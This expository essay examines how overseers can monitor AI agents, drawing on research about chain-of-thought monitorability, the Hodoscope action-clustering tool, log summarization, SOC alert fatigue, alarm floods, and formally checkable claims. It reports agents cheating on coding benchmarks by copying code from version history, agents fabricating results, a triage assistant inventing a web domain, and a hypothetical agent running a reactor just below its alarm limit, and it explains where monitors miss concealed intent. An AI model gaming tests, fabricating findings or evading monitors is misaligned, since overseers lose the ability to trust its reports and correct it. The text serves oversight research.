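A separate model isn't defending its own verdict when it summarizes the agent's work, provided that nobody trains it to make the agent look good. If it reads only the agent's transcript, it can reveal a search that the agent ran but did not report, but it has no more information about the network than the agent had. It would have to read the logs to find those requests. Two models from the same family may also overlook the same things. Anthropic used Claude to summarize Claude's work, but this was less of a problem there because the main concern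 was users with bad intentions.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers often read it to learn why an agent did something. This reasoning is a kind of self-report, since the agent writes it and can leave things out. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In research at OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could give them more control over it. Pachocki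 and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested whether an agent's reasoning and summaries help an AI monitor. They gave agents 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and had a second language model decide whether each task was malicious. The monitors typically caught 65% to 85% of the tasks and averaged 77%. Removing the agent's reasoning usually lowered the rate moderately. Hierarchical summarization raised the rate by up to 13%, and it helped Claude 4 Sonnet more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

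This rate is recall, so it does not show how many harmless tasks a monitor would flag from the summaries. The comparison with and without reasoning has a different weakness, because monitors that saw the reasoning also saw the user's instruction, which often revealed the malicious intent. In one task, the user told the agent to copy photos "stealthily" for unauthorized transfer, and the agent repeated the word in its reasoning. A monitor that saw this text flagged the task, while a monitor that saw only the copy command did not. An agent that repeats an openly malicious order is much easier to catch than one that conceals its intent.

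### Summaries that sort actions

Summaries can also help people find unusual behavior without any model deciding what is harmful. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that compares groups of agents, or one agent on different sets of tasks, and shows a reviewer what each group does more often than the others.

The tool first breaks each agent's work into single actions, such as running a command. A language model summarizes every action by its purpose and strips out the specifics, so that searches for a function in two different programs both become something like "search for relevant function definition". Without this step, the actions would tend to cluster by program instead of by behavior. A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for similar summaries, and a standard algorithm places these on a flat map. For each group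 g, the tool then estimates how densely its actions cover every point p of the map, and calculates

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f_h(p) over all other groups h

where f is the density. The map shows a region in red where Δ is positive, which means that group g acts this way more than the others do. The reviewer clicks on a few points there and reads the original actions. The tool can also suggest an order of review that favors red regions but keeps moving away from actions the reviewer has already seen.

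Commit0 tests whether agents can rewrite code removed from a program. MiniMax-M2.5 had a red cluster of actions in which it looked through the program's version history. The history still contained the original code, and the agent was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. Nobody had previously reported this flaw. Zhong and colleagues also rediscovered two known kinds of cheating, one on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, and one on SWE-bench, which tests fixing software faults and had a similar history leak. One model looked at the history in only 79 of its 4,006 actions on SWE-bench, but those actions formed a visible cluster.

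The researchers measured the effort saved by counting how many actions a reviewer would open before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The numbers are averages over ten runs.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
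| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method needed 6 to 23 times fewer actions than random review to find the first case of cheating. On SWE-bench, this advantage disappeared without the summaries. Using weaker models for summarizing and mapping made little difference, probably because a summary only has to be accurate enough to be mapped near similar ones. Because the measure stops at the first case, it doesn't show how many other kinds of cheating a reviewer would miss.

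The comparison can expose actions that look innocent individually. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking through the version history on SWE-bench, the model called this "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after reading a report of the leak. But the method works only if one group behaves differently from the others. If every agent had copied from the history equally often, no region would have turned red.

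The tool also leaves out what an overseer would need in the case of the guessed web addresses. The agent's mistake was in what it searched for, and the tool is designed to remove such specifics. It would summarize the failed search as something like "search logs for activity related to an alert", the same summary as thousands of sound searches. The tool is therefore more useful for checking whether an agent behaves strangely than for checking whether it was right about a particular alert.

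### Scoring a log summary

Agent actions are fairly orderly compared with system logs, where a few important lines may be scattered among many routine ones. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on using language models with logs, distinguishes *extractive* summaries, which select representative lines, from *abstractive* ones, which describe events in new words. An extractive summary cannot invent a line, but it can omit important ones.

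Most systems in the review group log lines by time, component or severity, pick out the ones that seem important, and give only those to the language model. Results depend heavily on this selection, so an omission can happen before the model starts writing. For example, a filter that keeps only errors would drop the attacker's successful login.

ROUGE, a common way of scoring summaries, is a family of measures that count the words or phrases a summary shares with a reference text written in advance. LogEval, a benchmark for log analysis, uses ROUGE alongside measures of whether the content is correct. Suppose the reference is "One sender made 412 failed requests and then logged in". The summary "One sender made 412 failed requests and then gave up" shares eight of its ten words with the reference and scores 80% on the simplest version of ROUGE. "After hundreds of rejected attempts, the same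 address gained access" shares none and scores zero. Only the first summary, which scores higher, would mislead an analyst into closing the case.

Ma and colleagues want summaries to identify their evidence, and want evaluators to test *faithfulness*, meaning whether the logs support a summary, rather than whether it sounds plausible. Evaluators can catch fabrications by splitting the summary into separate statements and looking for each in the logs. This check would miss omissions, because a summary consisting of one true and trivial sentence would pass. To catch omissions, someone has to list the important events from the logs first and then look for each in the summary. This takes much more work, since a person or program has to go through the logs without using the summary as a guide.

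Human judges can assess summaries better than word counts can, but they rarely do so under working conditions. Ma and colleagues note that research on log summaries still relies largely on benchmarks, and that a human rating is not evidence that a summary helps an operator during an incident.

### From the summary back to the record

Summaries can still be worth reading even if readers cannot detect omissions, because otherwise nobody would look at most of the record. But there is good reason not to treat a summary as conclusive. An overseer who accepts one knows only what its author chose to include, and an agent with something to hide would choose carefully.

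An overseer can use a summary to decide where to look, provided that each sentence links to the lines of the record that support it. Anthropic's reviewers followed citations from a report to the interactions, and Hodoscope's users can click through to the original action. An overseer who follows the links loses a few minutes to a fabricated sentence instead of making a wrong decision based on it, but automation bias makes overseers less likely to check.

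Links cannot lead to something that the summary leaves out, so the overseer also has to open some records whose summaries look harmless. If one in 100 of these records hides a problem, opening 100 at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one. If one in 10,000 does, the chance is 1%. Random checks can reveal a summarizer that regularly drops important events, but they will seldom catch a rare attack. To test how the summarizer handles rare events, a security team could plant harmless imitations of them in the logs and count how many appear in the summary.

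## Anomaly flags and alarms

Random checks seldom find rare problems, so most monitoring systems use anomaly flags, such as alerts in a security operations center or alarms in a control room, to direct people to specific parts of the raw record. A flag is also quicker to read than a summary.

Unusual data may not indicate a fault or an attack. A login at three in the morning is unusual, but the user may be traveling. Faults and attacks can also leave the data looking normal, in which case an anomaly flag will not reveal them. A pressure sensor frozen at an ordinary value gives steady readings, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password during working hours may do nothing out of the ordinary.

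### Limits, rules and learned models

The simplest flag is a fixed limit, such as an alarm that sounds when a reactor passes 180°C. If the temperature hovers around the limit, the alarm switches on and off repeatedly, which engineers call *chattering*. They can prevent it with a short delay or with a *deadband*, which keeps the alarm on until the temperature drops to, say, 177°C.

A rule combines several conditions, such as more than 100 failed requests from one sender within five minutes. This rule could have caught the attacker who guessed web addresses, but only if somebody had written it beforehand. An attacker who sent one request every ten seconds would stay below the threshold.

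A learned model estimates from past data what is normal and scores new data by how far it departs from that. In the simplest version, the score is the number of standard deviations from the average, (x − μ)/σ. If a server averages 2 gigabytes of outgoing data a night, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a night with 4 gigabytes scores 4. More elaborate models use hundreds of measurements, but someone still has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Learned models can find attacks that nobody foresaw. But if an intruder was already copying files when the training data was collected, the model will treat the copying as normal.

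What counts as normal can also vary enormously within one organization. At the Illinois supercomputing center, Yang and colleagues counted the blocked attack attempts against each machine over about two years. The median machine had 203 alerts and the most heavily targeted one had 388,502. A single threshold would hardly suit both, and if each machine had its own model, the models for rarely targeted machines would have little data.

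### Why most flags are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) showed that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, for a total of about 20 bad records.

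Suppose a detector flags 99% of the bad records and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 correct flags and 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000 false ones. Only about 2% of its flags are real. In general,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

where b is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless records that the detector flags. Here b is 0.00002, so the false alarms dominate unless F is tiny. Better recall hardly matters, since raising it from 99% to 100% would add one correct flag every five days. For two-thirds of the flags to be real, F would have to fall to 0.001%, or one mistake in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve this and still catch even half of the intrusions.

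Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. For example, suppose the scores of the harmless records follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of the 20 bad records follow the same curve centered on 4.

| Threshold | Bad records flagged | False flags a day | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.5 | 22,750 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 16.8 | 1,350 | 84% | 1.2% |
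| 4 | 10.0 | 32 | 50% | 24% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 16% | 92% |

A high threshold does less harm when an intrusion leaves many traces, because one flag may be enough to start an investigation. If an intrusion leaves ten records with independent scores, a threshold of 5 flags at least one of them 82% of the time, compared with 16% for an intrusion that leaves only one record.

### Alerts in security operations centers

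Analysts' accounts fit this arithmetic. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who put the share of false positives at 99% and said "we still have to look at them". The 99% figure was an impression, and experiences differ. One survey participant found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

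Many of these "false positives" turned out to be *benign triggers*, in which a rule fires correctly on legitimate activity. One interviewee described a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, a widely used programming platform. It fires constantly because many companies run old versions, some knowingly, to support older systems. The same interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command for deleting a database table. These were closer to plain false alarms, since nobody had sent the command.

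A more precise rule would eliminate the furniture alerts but not the Java ones. To dismiss the Java alerts, an analyst needs to know which old systems the company has decided to keep. That information often doesn't reach the SOC. In one case, analysts investigated a surge of unfamiliar traffic and eventually learned that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

Yang and colleagues found that at least 49% of the SOC's 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022 were benign triggers. They could not explain another 24%. The largest group of benign triggers, 2.7 million alerts, came from outside firms testing the SOC's defenses. Sorting the alerts took a great deal of work, partly because the SOC had not documented everything. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up.

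The center automatically blocks the sources of some alerts, which handled 45% of the total and left about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine. It is harder to establish how many such alerts nobody examines. Ndichu and colleagues define the *uninvestigated rate* as the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision, but their evidence of growing backlogs comes from industry reports. Few of the studies they reviewed tested their methods in working SOCs. They also describe analysts coping with too many alerts by, for example, suppressing whole categories or looking only at those marked severe, which gives attackers places to hide.

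Axelsson expected that if few alarms were real, people would learn to ignore all of them. *99% False Positives* describes a possible example. In 2013, a security tool at the US retailer Target detected malware designed to steal customers' card details. A security operations center in Bangalore passed the alarm to another in Minneapolis, which took no action.

A single case cannot show that earlier false alarms were the reason. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) had participants judge simulated alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group was slower and less precise, meaning that a smaller share of the alarms it accepted were real, but it did not miss significantly more of the real attacks. Its lower precision may not reflect worse judgment, because precision also falls when more of the alarms are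 false. Someone who recognizes 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% with the first group's alarms and 39% with the second's.

Correct judgments can also rest on weak reasons. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports that 12 operators in a working SOC judged 83% of alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. An overseer who checked only their verdicts would overestimate how well they understood the alarms.

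Analysts can also notice a correct flag too late. In November 2021, an attacker got into a database server at the Illinois center through a username with no password. The break-in raised no alert, but two minutes later the server began scanning outside machines. The scanning set off 1,100 alerts before an analyst noticed and cut the server off, almost three and a half hours after the break-in. An average machine there produced 0.14 alerts in four hours, with a standard deviation of 12.65, so this server was 87 standard deviations above the average. But it was the middle of the night, and the SOC received about 17,800 alerts that day. Yang and colleagues note that the attack would have been hard to detect if the intruder had stayed quiet after getting in.

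Acting on every signal takes a lot of resources, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. As a compromise, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set how long to wait before acting. More evidence may arrive during the wait. With the detector that flags 99% of bad records and 0.1% of harmless ones, one flag means a 2% chance of a real problem. A second, independent flag on the same case raises that chance to 95%.

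Flags are often not independent. For example, one nightly backup can set off two rules at once. Unusual combinations of flags may be more informative. Yang and colleagues scored each machine by how many rare types of alert it raised in a day, and all three successful attacks they could score stood out clearly. Three attacks are too few to show how many others the score would miss.

### Alarm floods in control rooms

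Industrial operators have the same problem, and engineers have written detailed standards for it. An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for process plants, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

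The guide takes its targets from two main documents. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 is a British guide from an association of engineering companies. Its current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The targets below come from earlier editions and apply to large plants with a central control room.

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
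|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, plant stable | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |

The average of one alarm in ten minutes reflects how long an operator needs to assess a problem, act and see the plant respond. By this standard, the Illinois SOC was permanently flooded. Its 13,800 remaining alerts a day amount to 96 every ten minutes, or nearly 11 for each of the nine team members even if they had all worked around the clock.

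Plants reduce the number of alarms through *alarm rationalization*, a review of which alarms should exist and how each should be set. A group that includes operators and engineers from several fields examines each alarm and records the reason for keeping it. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, provides a useful test. Every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to carry out that response. Even an accurate alarm fails this test if it calls for no action.

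The group also gives each alarm a priority. The guide suggests making about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high, since a long list of top-priority alarms does not help anyone decide what to do first. A full review takes a lot of work, so plants may begin with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. Engineers can estimate the benefit beforehand by working out which of the past month's alarms would still have sounded under the new settings.

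A flood of alarms contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes: a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, the displays gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Large numbers of alarms had been going off for five hours. According to HSE's full investigation report, the two operators received 275 in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or about 250 in ten minutes, which is 25 times the rate at which a flood begins.

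Each of these alarms could have been accurate without helping the operators find the cause. When one valve closes, levels and pressures change throughout the unit, and each change can set off its own alarm. The operators needed to see how the alarms were connected, but the displays did not show this.

Alarm-rate targets measure how busy the operator is, not how many real problems the alarms catch, so a plant could meet all of them by deleting useful alarms. Alarm rationalization guards against this by making engineers consider what each alarm is for. They can do so because they know how the plant can fail and what an operator can do about it. A security operations center has less of this knowledge. It can drop alerts that call for no response, but attackers keep changing their methods and may deliberately do things that no rule covers.

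### Weighing a missed problem against a false alarm

Neither the arithmetic nor the standards settle how high a threshold should be, because that depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a case is a real problem. Closing it costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of missing a real problem. Escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of investigating a harmless case. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when

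p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose using a probability threshold to advise analysts on which alerts to investigate. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. An alert with a 10% chance of being an attack should then go to an investigator, even though it is probably harmless.

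They tested the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labeled network traffic, using two standard detection models. They compared their threshold with a default of 0.5 and with that of a cautious analyst who escalates only at 0.7 or above. The 0.7 threshold missed more attacks, and they report that their own threshold cut the total cost by orders of magnitude.

This is weak evidence that the method would help a real SOC. No analysts took part, so the cautious rule is an assumption about how people behave. The total cost uses the same ten-to-one weighting that determined the threshold, which gives the threshold rule a built-in advantage. The method also includes a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even if they fall below the threshold. But the safety rule never changes a decision, because it applies only to probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, which are all above the threshold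 of 0.09.

The formula also requires accurate probabilities, which depend on the base rate. In Axelsson's installation, the average flag had a 2% chance of being real. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst following the formula would close such a flag unread. Investigating it would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 50 times as bad.

A serious breach may well cost thousands of times more than a few minutes of an analyst's time, which would justify opening every flag, but at ten minutes each, a thousand flags a day would take 167 hours. The formula assigns every false alarm the same cost, but in an overloaded SOC each one also delays the alerts behind it. A team with limited hours could instead rank alerts by p × C_miss, the expected cost of ignoring them, and work down the list. A likely attack on an office printer might then rank below a less likely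 one on the server that stores everyone's passwords.

### Flags on the agent's own conduct

An alarm about a hot reactor does not show whether the AI agent in charge caused the problem, overlooked it or is already correcting it. To monitor the agent, an overseer needs flags based on the agent's behavior, such as how many alerts it closes, how many searches it runs or which tools it uses. These flags can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop or suddenly closes twice as many alerts as before, but they do not catch an agent whose mistakes look like ordinary activity.

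The agent that missed the guessed web addresses ran a search, found nothing new and closed the alert, just as it would have done with a harmless one. Overseers could not detect such mistakes from totals either. In the larger test described earlier, the triage system AIDA closed 1,017 of 1,247 alerts, including seven attacks. If it had caught all seven, it would have closed 81.0% of the alerts instead of 81.6%. With that many alerts, chance alone typically moves the share by about one percentage point.

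If a reactor's alarm is set at 180°C, an agent in the control room could run it at 179°C all week to increase output without triggering the alarm. An experienced operator might object to running so close to the limit. A learned model of the agent's behavior might not flag it either. If the agent had always run the reactor this hot, the model would classify 179°C as normal and would flag the agent only for switching to more cautious operation.

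Security teams have similar trouble with intruders who use valid accounts. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues compared with the alert data, four raised no relevant network alert, and all four involved a compromised user account. Some of these intruders stole only a little data or sent a few phishing emails, and researchers at the center legitimately log in from all over the world. An AI agent is even harder to distinguish this way, because it is supposed to be using its account.

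An overseer who knows of a weakness can write a rule for it. One such rule could flag every alert that the agent closed based on no record other than the alert itself, which would have caught the missed scan. It would also flag many correct closures, since finding nothing is the normal result of investigating a harmless alert. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how many closures it flags and how quickly a person can check each one.

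The Illinois center added a rule of this kind after an intruder used a compromised account to mine cryptocurrency on its servers. That intrusion had raised no network alert, and the SOC learned of it from another source. The rule later detected someone mining cryptocurrency from an internal account.

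## Claims that someone else can check

A rule written after one break-in mostly catches similar ones. When an agent closes other alerts, the overseer depends on the agent's reasons, which are much more useful if someone else can test them.

### The parts of a claim

A checkable claim has four parts: the statement, the records it is based on, the test, and the result the test would give if the statement were false. "I found nothing suspicious" lacks the last part, because no particular search result would contradict it.

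Suppose an agent closes an alert about an office computer and writes, "this computer contacted no outside server between 02:00 and 04:00". Someone else can check this by querying the firewall's log of connections leaving the company for any that came from the computer's network address during those two hours. If the statement is false, the query should return at least one line.

An empty result supports the statement, but a broken test also gives one. If the firewall stopped recording at 01:50, the query will find nothing, whatever the computer did. If the firewall's clock runs an hour fast, a connection made at 03:30 appears in the log at 04:30, outside the search. The overseer therefore needs both the query and evidence that the log is reliable.

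| Why the query might miss a connection | What would rule this out |
|---|---|
| The firewall stopped recording | Log lines from other computers throughout the two hours |
| Its clock was wrong | An event that a second, reliable clock also timed |
| The computer had a different address that night | The network's record of which machine held which address |
| The query contains a mistake | The same query, run on a period with a known connection |
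| The connection bypassed the firewall | The computer's own record of its connections |

Running the query on a period with a known connection takes little effort and can reveal several faults. If the computer fetched an update at 01:00, a search from 00:30 to 01:30 should find that connection. If it doesn't, the empty result for the later period is worthless as evidence. But this test would not reveal that the firewall stopped at 01:50, so the overseer also needs log lines from the two hours in question. A SOC could program its log system to attach most of this evidence to each query result, since nobody would gather it all by hand for every alert.

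### Four forms, from weak to strong

A quoted record is the weakest form of checkable claim. An agent might quote the log line that shows the update at 01:00, and the overseer can look it up. This check exposes an invented or altered quotation, but the quotation can't show what the surrounding lines contain or that something did not happen.

A query that anyone can rerun is stronger evidence than a quotation because it covers every line in the log. It can support a count ("12 failed logins") or an absence ("no outside connections"). The overseer, or software the agent does not control, has to rerun the query, because a result pasted into the agent's report is only another quotation.

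Comparing the result with another data source also tests the log itself. If the firewall and the computer's own records both show no connection, a fault in only one of them could not explain the result. The two sources should have as little in common as possible, because if both pass through the same collection program, one failure there could remove the connection from both.

The strictest form is a formal rule, a condition written precisely enough for software to decide whether a set of facts satisfies it. A SOC could require that an agent search by sender and by web address before closing any alert about a web request. Software can apply this rule to 10,000 closures without overlooking a condition. But the software doesn't check whether the facts are true, so a correctly applied rule that relies on one faulty log can provide weaker evidence than two independent logs that agree.

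### Evidence that analysts could check at a glance

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports a 14-month field study of how analysts used an agent's evidence. Two doctoral students joined a large university's security operations center as tier 1 analysts and built an AI agent, the Companion. They first used it for their own work, then offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. The researchers analyzed 108 tickets from six of these colleagues. Each ticket is the file on one alert, and the analyst closes the ticket with a written report.

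The Companion searches the logs, works out which device held a network address and who owns it, checks with outside services whether an address has a bad reputation, and then drafts the report. It can use only a fixed set of read-only tools, so a bad investigation can waste time but cannot disable an account or delete a file. This protection works even if nobody reads the Companion's queries.

The first version of the Companion gave its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. In the first four weeks, they used the Companion on only three tickets. The researchers then added a separate program that opened the corresponding page and saved a screenshot whenever the Companion looked something up. The language model handled only text and could not have produced the images, so analysts could trust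 that the page looked that way.

The Companion's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Analysts told the researchers they had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so it is plausible that the images mattered. But analysts were also learning to customize the Companion's instructions, and the researchers improved the report layout in July. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not separate these effects.

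Analysts reused the Companion's text, in whole or in part, in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict in only 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). Often they accepted the evidence but had context that the Companion lacked. For example, its verdict was uncertain for 15 alerts set off by a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed them as harmless because students at the university often use such services.

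These figures do not show that the reports were correct. The study was observational, analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and they saw its reasoning before reaching their own verdict. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. The published counts imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the Companion's "benign" verdicts. Perhaps all 38 were right, but an attack that both the Companion and the analyst missed would also be recorded as an agreed "benign" verdict.

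The researchers found some errors. In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's output. It looked like a real finding, and the analyst discovered it was made up only by asking where the domain had come from. In another case, the alert's background references linked to a page about a known piece of malware. The Companion treated the malware as if it had been on the computer and looked it up. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine, but it would not have been evidence that the malware was on the computer.

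The researchers estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time. Two of them closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, and estimated that tickets took them 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes without the Companion. The third took 20.6 minutes and estimated that, without the Companion, a routine ticket took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30, but still reported saving 10 minutes per ticket. The measured times include interruptions, so the analysts may have saved more than the medians suggest. But the comparison is weak because nobody had timed their work without the Companion.

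### Leaving the logic to software

A screenshot can establish a single fact, but many verdicts depend on several. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model should establish the individual facts and software should combine them. The model splits a user's instructions into small questions about what the agent did. Ordinary code answers the questions it can, such as those about prices and dates, and the model answers the rest. The system then writes the requirements as rules in Dafny, a programming language designed for proving programs correct. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, checks whether the facts satisfy every rule.

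In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day of arrival if the trip involves a flight. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. The $750 total is within budget, but the system rejects the booking because the hotel stay starts a day too early. An AI judge reading the whole record could easily overlook the one-day difference.

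The same example contains a translation error. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule only requires it to start no earlier than that. Z3 would apply this rule correctly and accept a booking from March 20, which would leave the traveler with nowhere to stay for four nights.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on the work of seven agent models in three benchmarks and report an average improvement of 16.6% over ordinary AI judges. The gain was largest on a benchmark of agents that invent results instead of admitting failure, where accuracy rose from 61–71% to 90–97%, depending on the agent. On complicated service tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, accuracy rose by 5 to 12 percentage points. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy.

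An ordinary judge that could write and run Python programs reached only 70–80% accuracy on the deception benchmark. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the guarantees of formal proof. But ordinary code can compare two known dates as reliably as a theorem prover can, so much of the benefit may come from splitting the instructions into small questions.

Three AI models, rather than people, determined the correct answers by voting on each record. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main tests. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with a panel of AI models, which could have missed some of the same fabrications. Zhou and colleagues found that the system's remaining errors came mainly from the language model, which sometimes split the instructions wrongly or misread what the agent had done.

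### Can people tell whether a rule is right?

Someone still has to confirm that a formal rule expresses what the user wanted, which is especially hard for rules about the order and timing of events. Engineers often write these rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for stating what must be true at different times. In linear temporal logic, the main terms are "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, "always, if an alert opens, then eventually someone closes or escalates it" means that no alert is ignored forever. Signal temporal logic adds measured values and time limits, so engineers can use it to require that a reactor return below 180°C within ten minutes of exceeding it.

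Familiar words can mislead in linear temporal logic. "The valve stays shut until the pressure falls" also requires the pressure to fall at some point, whereas in everyday English the pressure might never fall and the valve could stay shut. Leaving out "always" can be worse, because the rule "if the pressure is high, the valve is open" then applies only to the first moment of the record. A plant would pass even if the valve jammed shut an hour later.

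Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such misunderstandings after two of them attended a research talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and the audience did not notice. They had 90 students write and answer questions, then tested three more groups with the most revealing questions.

| Group | Wrong answers when translating a rule into English | Wrong answers when writing a rule from English |
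|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later course | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing rules was leaving out "always". People were better at reading rules, but someone who understands what a rule says may still not be able to tell whether it is good enough. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each rule, they had to decide that every plan that followed it would win, that some such plans could lose, or that no plan could follow it at all.

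On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so a person who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants were biased toward approval. They usually judged valid rules correctly but were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the team to lose. People familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English or showing the rule as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English.

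The task was new to everyone and the training was short, so engineers checking rules for a plant they know well would probably do better. But approving a rule that permits failure is a serious mistake for an overseer, and the study gives little reason to think that plain wording prevents it. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside the rule, but they have not tested this. An overseer could also run the rule on cases with known answers. If the rule accepts both a normal day at the plant and a copy of that day in which the valve jams, it is wrong, and the overseer can find this out without reading a formula. One test booking with a late hotel would also have exposed the mistake in the Paris rule.

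### When passing a check counts as evidence

People may have time for only a few checks, even if they understand all of them. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when passing some checks justifies accepting a larger claim. They build on *interactive proofs* from computer science, in which a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest.

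In the main example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer first lists every requirement, such as Lee's keynote not overlapping with Lee's panel. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails.

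Passing such a check counts as evidence because the organizer's list is complete, the records stay fixed and the draw is random. Together, these conditions give each check a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the system answers. If there are J requirements and the organizer carries out a check correctly with probability c, that chance is at least c/J. A false claim therefore passes n checks with a probability of at most

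(1 − c/J)ⁿ

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the organizer needs 332 passed checks to bring this below 5%. Random draws repeat some requirements and miss others, so going through the list of 100 once would be quicker.

Extra checks also give a correct schedule more chances to fail by mistake. An organizer who carries out 99% of checks correctly needs a schedule to pass 302 checks. If every mistake made a check fail, a schedule without conflicts would pass all 302 only about 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues have not measured how reliably people carry out such checks, and they take this reliability as given in their formulas.

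Some tests are much stronger because each one covers the whole claim. To check a large matrix multiplication, a verifier can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones. If any entry in the answer is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time. A wrong answer therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks, each with a new random list. A log query has a similar advantage because it examines every line, and a single contrary record changes its result. One correct query is therefore better evidence for the claim about the office computer than any number of quoted lines.

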